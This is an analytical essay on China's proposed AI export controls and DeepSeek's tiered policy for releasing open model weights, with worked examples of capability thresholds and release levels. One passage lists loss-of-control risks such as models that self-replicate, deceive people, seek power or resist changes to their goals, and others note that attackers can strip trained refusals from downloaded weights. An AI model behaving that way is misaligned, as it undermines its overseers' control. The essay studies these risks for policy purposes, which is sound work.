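Under capability-based rules, those who support open weights on national security grounds would give up less than the companies would, because a ministry or a bank could still receive a restricted model privately and run it offline. But China would lose some of the influence abroad that Zhang Huibin and Xu hope for, because developers in other countries would get only its second-best models.

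Gao Xi's reason for open release is harder to reconcile with tiers. He told the Wuzhen audience that DeepSeek publishes its models so that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities, arrives sooner. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, he wants it in one, because a cure that comes a year late is too late for some patients. For Gao, every month spent assessing a model means lives lost. Many safety scientists would welcome the delay, since they think AI is already advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. A tiered rule can let the two sides agree on how to treat particular models, but they would still disagree about how long an assessment should take.

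## Capability tiers in the export rules and in DeepSeek's release policy

Two sets of graded rules appeared outside the law journals in late 2026. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls that depend partly on how large and capable an AI model is. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter conditions for releasing the weights of its more dangerous models. The government's proposal would be legally binding but would allow almost any open release, whereas DeepSeek's policy could stop a release but is applied only by DeepSeek itself.

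### From the summer talks to the October proposal

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the planning agency, the NDRC, took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. These options look much like the three tiers Chen Bing presented in May, though the similarity doesn't prove that the ministry used his scheme.

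The officials seem to have worried more about losing technology than about misuse. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) lists training data and chip designs alongside the models. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing Western acquisition and technology transfer.

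The Ministry of Commerce issued the proposal jointly with the science ministry in announcement No. 48 (2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can freely export any technology not in the catalogue.

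The ministry's spokesperson said the prohibited list would include technology for having AI generate and mutate malicious code, and the restricted list would include technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more prohibited entries, one for large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and another for agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

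Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that restrictions on large models in general begin at two trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives a fuller list of criteria from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. A model would face restrictions if it had more than two trillion parameters, used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, or ranked among the global top ten in capability. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than "core data", would face restrictions whatever their size.

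So officials used size as a shortcut, though none of the scholars had proposed using size alone. They also borrowed the scholars' vocabulary. The spokesperson said the proposal's easier procedures reflect the idea of managing technology by tier and category (分级分类).

Those easier procedures matter most for open weights. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company that open-sources AI technology in future would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as *ji bao ji chu* (即报即出), roughly "out as soon as you declare it".

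### Kimi K3 under the October rules

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold. It also met the capability threshold last summer. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several composite benchmarks.

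K3 probably falls short of the limit on training compute, though. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the total would be 6 × 104 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is a quarter of the 10²⁶ limit, which K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach. The limit is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. If officials had relied on it alone, the rules would, on this estimate, have missed one of the strongest models in China.

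"Top ten" is a useful addition because it can cover a small model that is unusually good. But it's unclear which ranking counts, and whether it should count model families or individual versions. If three American companies each offer four versions of their best model, a Chinese model could be fourth among families and thirteenth among versions. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the registration rules, so Moonshot would have to pick a ranking without knowing whether the ministry would agree.

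The table takes K3 and an imagined successor of the same size, still unpublished, through the proposal as the ministry has explained it.

| What Moonshot does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Leaves K3's weights online | Outside the controls, because they are already public |
| Publishes the successor's weights | Automatic licence |
| Sells access to the successor abroad through an API or app | Outside the controls |
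| Runs the successor in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the successor on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary licence for a restricted technology |

Leaving K3 alone is sensible, since a licence could not recall copies that are already out. The second and last rows are much harder to reconcile. Moonshot could give the successor to everyone in the world with a licence that officials issue almost at once, but giving the same file to one bank would require closer review, even though the bank would sign a contract and Moonshot would know who had the weights. Anyone who takes irreversibility seriously would review the public upload most strictly.

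The difference may also influence whether companies publish their weights. If ByteDance wanted to sell a closed Doubao model to Brazilian banks that insist on running it themselves, it could apply for a licence for each sale, or publish the weights with an automatic licence and charge the banks for support. Most companies wouldn't give away a flagship model just to avoid paperwork, but the rule still gives them a reason to publish. Foreign readers had expected export controls to do the opposite.

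### What the controls would still restrain

The export rules mainly target private transfers. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies have to register a listed technology before they sell the rights to it abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its Chinese owner come under foreign control, which covers foreign takeovers. Such takeovers were a concern at the time. Caixin had reported in April that the NDRC demanded the reversal of Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus.

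The export rules could also restrict the sale of knowledge that a weight release leaves out. If Moonshot sold K3's training data and complete recipe to a foreign laboratory, it could hardly claim that all of it was already in the public domain. Restricting such sales would fit the argument that publishing weights gives away some know-how and that China should at least keep the rest.

The prohibited entry on malicious code could do more for safety, because the automatic licence can't easily apply to a technology that nobody may export. Its effect depends on how officials read it. It will stop few releases by well-known laboratories if it covers only tools built to produce malware, but would catch most good coding models if it covers any model able to write working attack code, as CAICT's tests of 15 of them suggest. The word "could" in Huang Li's negative list creates the same difficulty.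 The narrow reading seems much more likely, because the broad one would contradict everything else the ministry said about open source.

The restricted list would do little on its own, as its entry on finding flaws shows. Heron, the invented model that is very good at finding flaws, nearly fits that entry's description. Chen and Huang would both have restricted Heron's release. Under the October proposal, it would get a licence automatically if it were open-sourced, and the ministry's explanation doesn't mention a safety test as a condition.

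That fits poorly with the ministry's reasons for the controls. The spokesperson said that non-state groups or malicious buyers who obtained such technology could endanger China and humanity, and that the controls should keep AI under human control. Those groups can download publicly released weights as easily as anyone else. The ministry did not argue that releasing another model adds little risk when equally strong ones are already public. That argument would also not cover a model far ahead of every earlier open one, which would still get the automatic licence.

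Even an automatic licence tells officials what a company is about to publish, and it creates a procedure they could tighten later without writing a new one. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing isn't stopping open releases but is making clear that it can. The ministry has also promised to drop technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so the controls may be lifted from older technologies as well as extended to new ones.

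### The Chinese explanations and the first registrations

Chinese officials and state media insisted for much of the following week that little would change. The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country, whereas AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked it to competition with the United States. Analysts quoted by Global Times said that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it has to guard against losing core technologies. They also said companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules.

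Stan reports that Yuyuan Tantian's account described three targets: data, sensitive uses and computing power. These did not include the risk of a stranger retraining a downloaded model. Yuyuan Tantian also assured readers that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Concordia AI reached a similar view from a safety perspective, and put "not the end of open weight" in the title of its 29 October briefing.

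On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Foreigners had already long been using both companies' models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the change concerns transferring the technology, while access to a hosted service stays outside the rules. The companies didn't immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the account's report of what the companies had obtained.

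The phrase "obtained rights" is puzzling because the announcement requires exporters to register before exporting but doesn't require them to wait for approval. If registration is only a notification, the companies gained no right they didn't already have. If officials treat it as permission, China already has an approval step for open releases, though evidently a fast one. The two companies' experience doesn't show which is true, because officials had good reason to process famous applicants quickly while the industry was nervous.

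The form suits a private sale better than a public release. Exporters have to name the recipient, the destination country, the use and the expected price, but weights released under the MIT License are free to anyone, in any country, for any use. If the ministries want the register to help with safety, they could replace those questions with ones about test results.

The public had until 15 November to comment. It isn't clear what the ministries will change as a result. The registration duty remains until a revised catalogue takes effect.

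### DeepSeek's levels

DeepSeek's policy considers how dangerous a model would be if strangers had it, which the export proposal mostly leaves out. Moonshot had already released K3 in stages, and Concordia AI noted in September that Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek now has written conditions for moving from a hosted service to published weights.

DeepSeek examines each model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Beijing News reports that the last category includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals. DeepSeek's list is therefore broader than Huang Li's.

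Evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Liu Xiaojie gives the example of deception, which a model may be able to carry out without tending to. This distinction between capability and inclination is useful for judging the risk of accidents, where people run the model more or less as DeepSeek made it. It is less useful for judging the risk of misuse, because someone who has the weights can train the model to have the inclination.

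Before any open release, DeepSeek also repeats the tests with the service's outer filters switched off. This is better than testing only the hosted version, but an attacker can remove the model's trained refusals too. If DeepSeek removes only the filters, it will measure the model as released and may underestimate what an attacker could do with a modified version.

The results put the model into one of three levels, separately for each kind of risk:

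| Level | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

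A red line is a level of danger that a model must not reach. A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to that level after DeepSeek has applied its safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to iFeng Tech.

Grading each risk separately prevents a good average across risks from hiding one bad result. Heron, which is weak in biology but very strong at finding flaws, would be L1 for biology and at least L2 for cyberattacks. K3 is a real example, since it averaged 17 steps in the simulated network attack, between the best earlier open model and the strongest closed ones. A DeepSeek model with the same result would have been L2 for cyberattacks the day before Moonshot published K3's weights.

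One day later, a DeepSeek model that reached step 16 would have been L1.

### A bar that other laboratories can raise

The main weakness of the levels is that they depend on what other laboratories have published, and those laboratories may have been careless. As an invented example, suppose that evaluators score hacking ability from 0 to 100, that a score of 60 crosses the red line, and that the strongest closed model stays at 75.

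| Date | Strongest open model | DeepSeek's candidate | Level | Above the red line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 45 | L2 | No |
| June | 56, from another laboratory | 54 | L1 | No |
| December | 65, from a third laboratory | 63 | L1 | Yes |

In January, DeepSeek's committee looks at a fairly harmless model because it would be the best one available for download. By December the company has a much more dangerous model, but the policy requires less because another laboratory has published a stronger one. A model scoring 63 is no safer in December than it was in January, when it would have been L2 and a red-line analysis would have shown that it was over the line.

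A model that DeepSeek holds back at L3, the top tier, can also fall to L2 when closed models improve, and to L1 once a laboratory publishes a stronger open model. UK AISI found that open models had recently been four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattacks. If that lag holds, a decision not to release an L3 model might in practice only delay its release by about half a year. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used the time to fix vulnerabilities.

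DeepSeek has a reasonable defence based on marginal risk. Once criminals can download a model that scores 65, releasing one that scores 63 adds little to what they can do. This argument is often right for a single release, and a policy that ignored it would penalise careful companies for others' carelessness.

A weaker model can add to the danger if it is much cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long attack attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 buys 21 attempts with the first or 840 with the second. Suppose, with invented success rates, that a stronger model succeeds in 2% of attempts at the higher price and a weaker one in 0.5% at the lower price. If the attempts are independent, $1,000 gives an attacker about a 35% chance of at least one success with the stronger model and over 98% with the weaker. A comparison of ability per attempt would still rate the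 weaker model L1. According to Liu, DeepSeek recognises that risk depends on resources and circumstances as well as ability, so its evaluators could take price into account. They would have to use their judgment to do so, because the levels compare capabilities.

The relative rule also makes the least cautious laboratory very influential. If a company without a release policy publishes a model over the red line, it loosens the release conditions for every company that copied DeepSeek's levels. Several careful laboratories could then follow it, each correctly noting that its own model was not the strongest.

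### Does the cumulative record solve this?

DeepSeek seems to have recognized part of the problem. According to Cheng, evaluators have to record five things about each kind of harm: how severe it is, how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, the model's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal a series of small steps that adds up to a large one.

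Whether it does depends on what the evaluators add up. In the example, DeepSeek's January model raises the best open score from 40 to 45, and its two later models don't raise it at all. If "cumulative" means the total that DeepSeek's own releases have added, the December entry is 5 points and wouldn't warn anybody. If it means the whole rise since January, to which many laboratories contributed, the entry is 25 points and would serve as a warning, because it includes the increase that took open models past the red line.

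For the record to work, someone must also be required to act on it. The policy bars DeepSeek from publishing a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, so evaluators could in principle stop even an L1 release. But L1 doesn't require committee approval or the extra red-line analysis, and the L1 rating gives an evaluator an easy reason to let a release proceed despite a worrying cumulative figure. The record is a partial answer, and a busy company would probably find it the easiest part of the policy to neglect.

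DeepSeek could do more with a small change, by requiring a red-line analysis at L1 whenever the strongest open model has itself come close to a red line. Harmless models would still pass quickly, and the comparison with other laboratories would still count as evidence of marginal risk. But DeepSeek could no longer skip the analysis because someone else had already released a dangerous model.

### A committee inside the company

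DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee approves L2 and L3 releases. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu reports that outside experts can join when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release.

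These arrangements are better than leaving the choice to the person who wants to announce the model, but they don't make the committee independent. Every regular member works for DeepSeek, and some build the models or run the products. DeepSeek can also overrule, replace or abolish the committee. The proposals by Chen and by Liao and Zhang would involve regulators or a permanent assessment centre.

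Outsiders will also have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. The model card will summarise the test results, but ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. An evaluator at another laboratory can therefore test the released weights and disagree with DeepSeek's conclusion, but may not be able to find out where their reasoning differs. There is some case for secrecy, since a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a weapon could help someone trying to build one. DeepSeek could show that account to a few outside evaluators without publishing it.

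The model card may help DeepSeek legally under the Supreme People's Court's September opinion, because a card with real test results would be much stronger evidence than the standard disclaimer in the MIT License. Cheng reports that the licence and terms of use are supposed to address the four kinds of harm, but the MIT License places practically no limits on use, so DeepSeek would have to add separate terms. Criminals would ignore these terms, but they might matter in a lawsuit against a careless company.

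Chinese coverage of the policy was mostly favourable but raised specific doubts. Beijing News stressed that DeepSeek wants to manage the risks of releasing weights while keeping the benefits, and doesn't regard openness itself as the risk. Cheng presented the policy as a leading company restricting the release of its frontier models, but wrote that its success would depend on whether DeepSeek can keep up the tests without filters, quantify the safety margin, and respond to warning signs after a release. Liu doubted that companies will keep such promises when money is at stake, and compared the policy with recent American steps. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek made no comparable promise about training. Its levels govern what it releases,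 so they would do little about an accident with a model still on its own machines.

The export proposal and DeepSeek's policy do not yet depend on each other. A company with no levels, committee or tests would get the same automatic licence as DeepSeek, and its release could then lower the level DeepSeek assigns to its next model. The ministry could close much of that gap by keeping the licence automatic for small models and asking for test results for models above its existing thresholds. These tests would be run with the outer filters off and the refusals trained away. Companies would already be filling in a form, and DeepSeek would already have some of the results.
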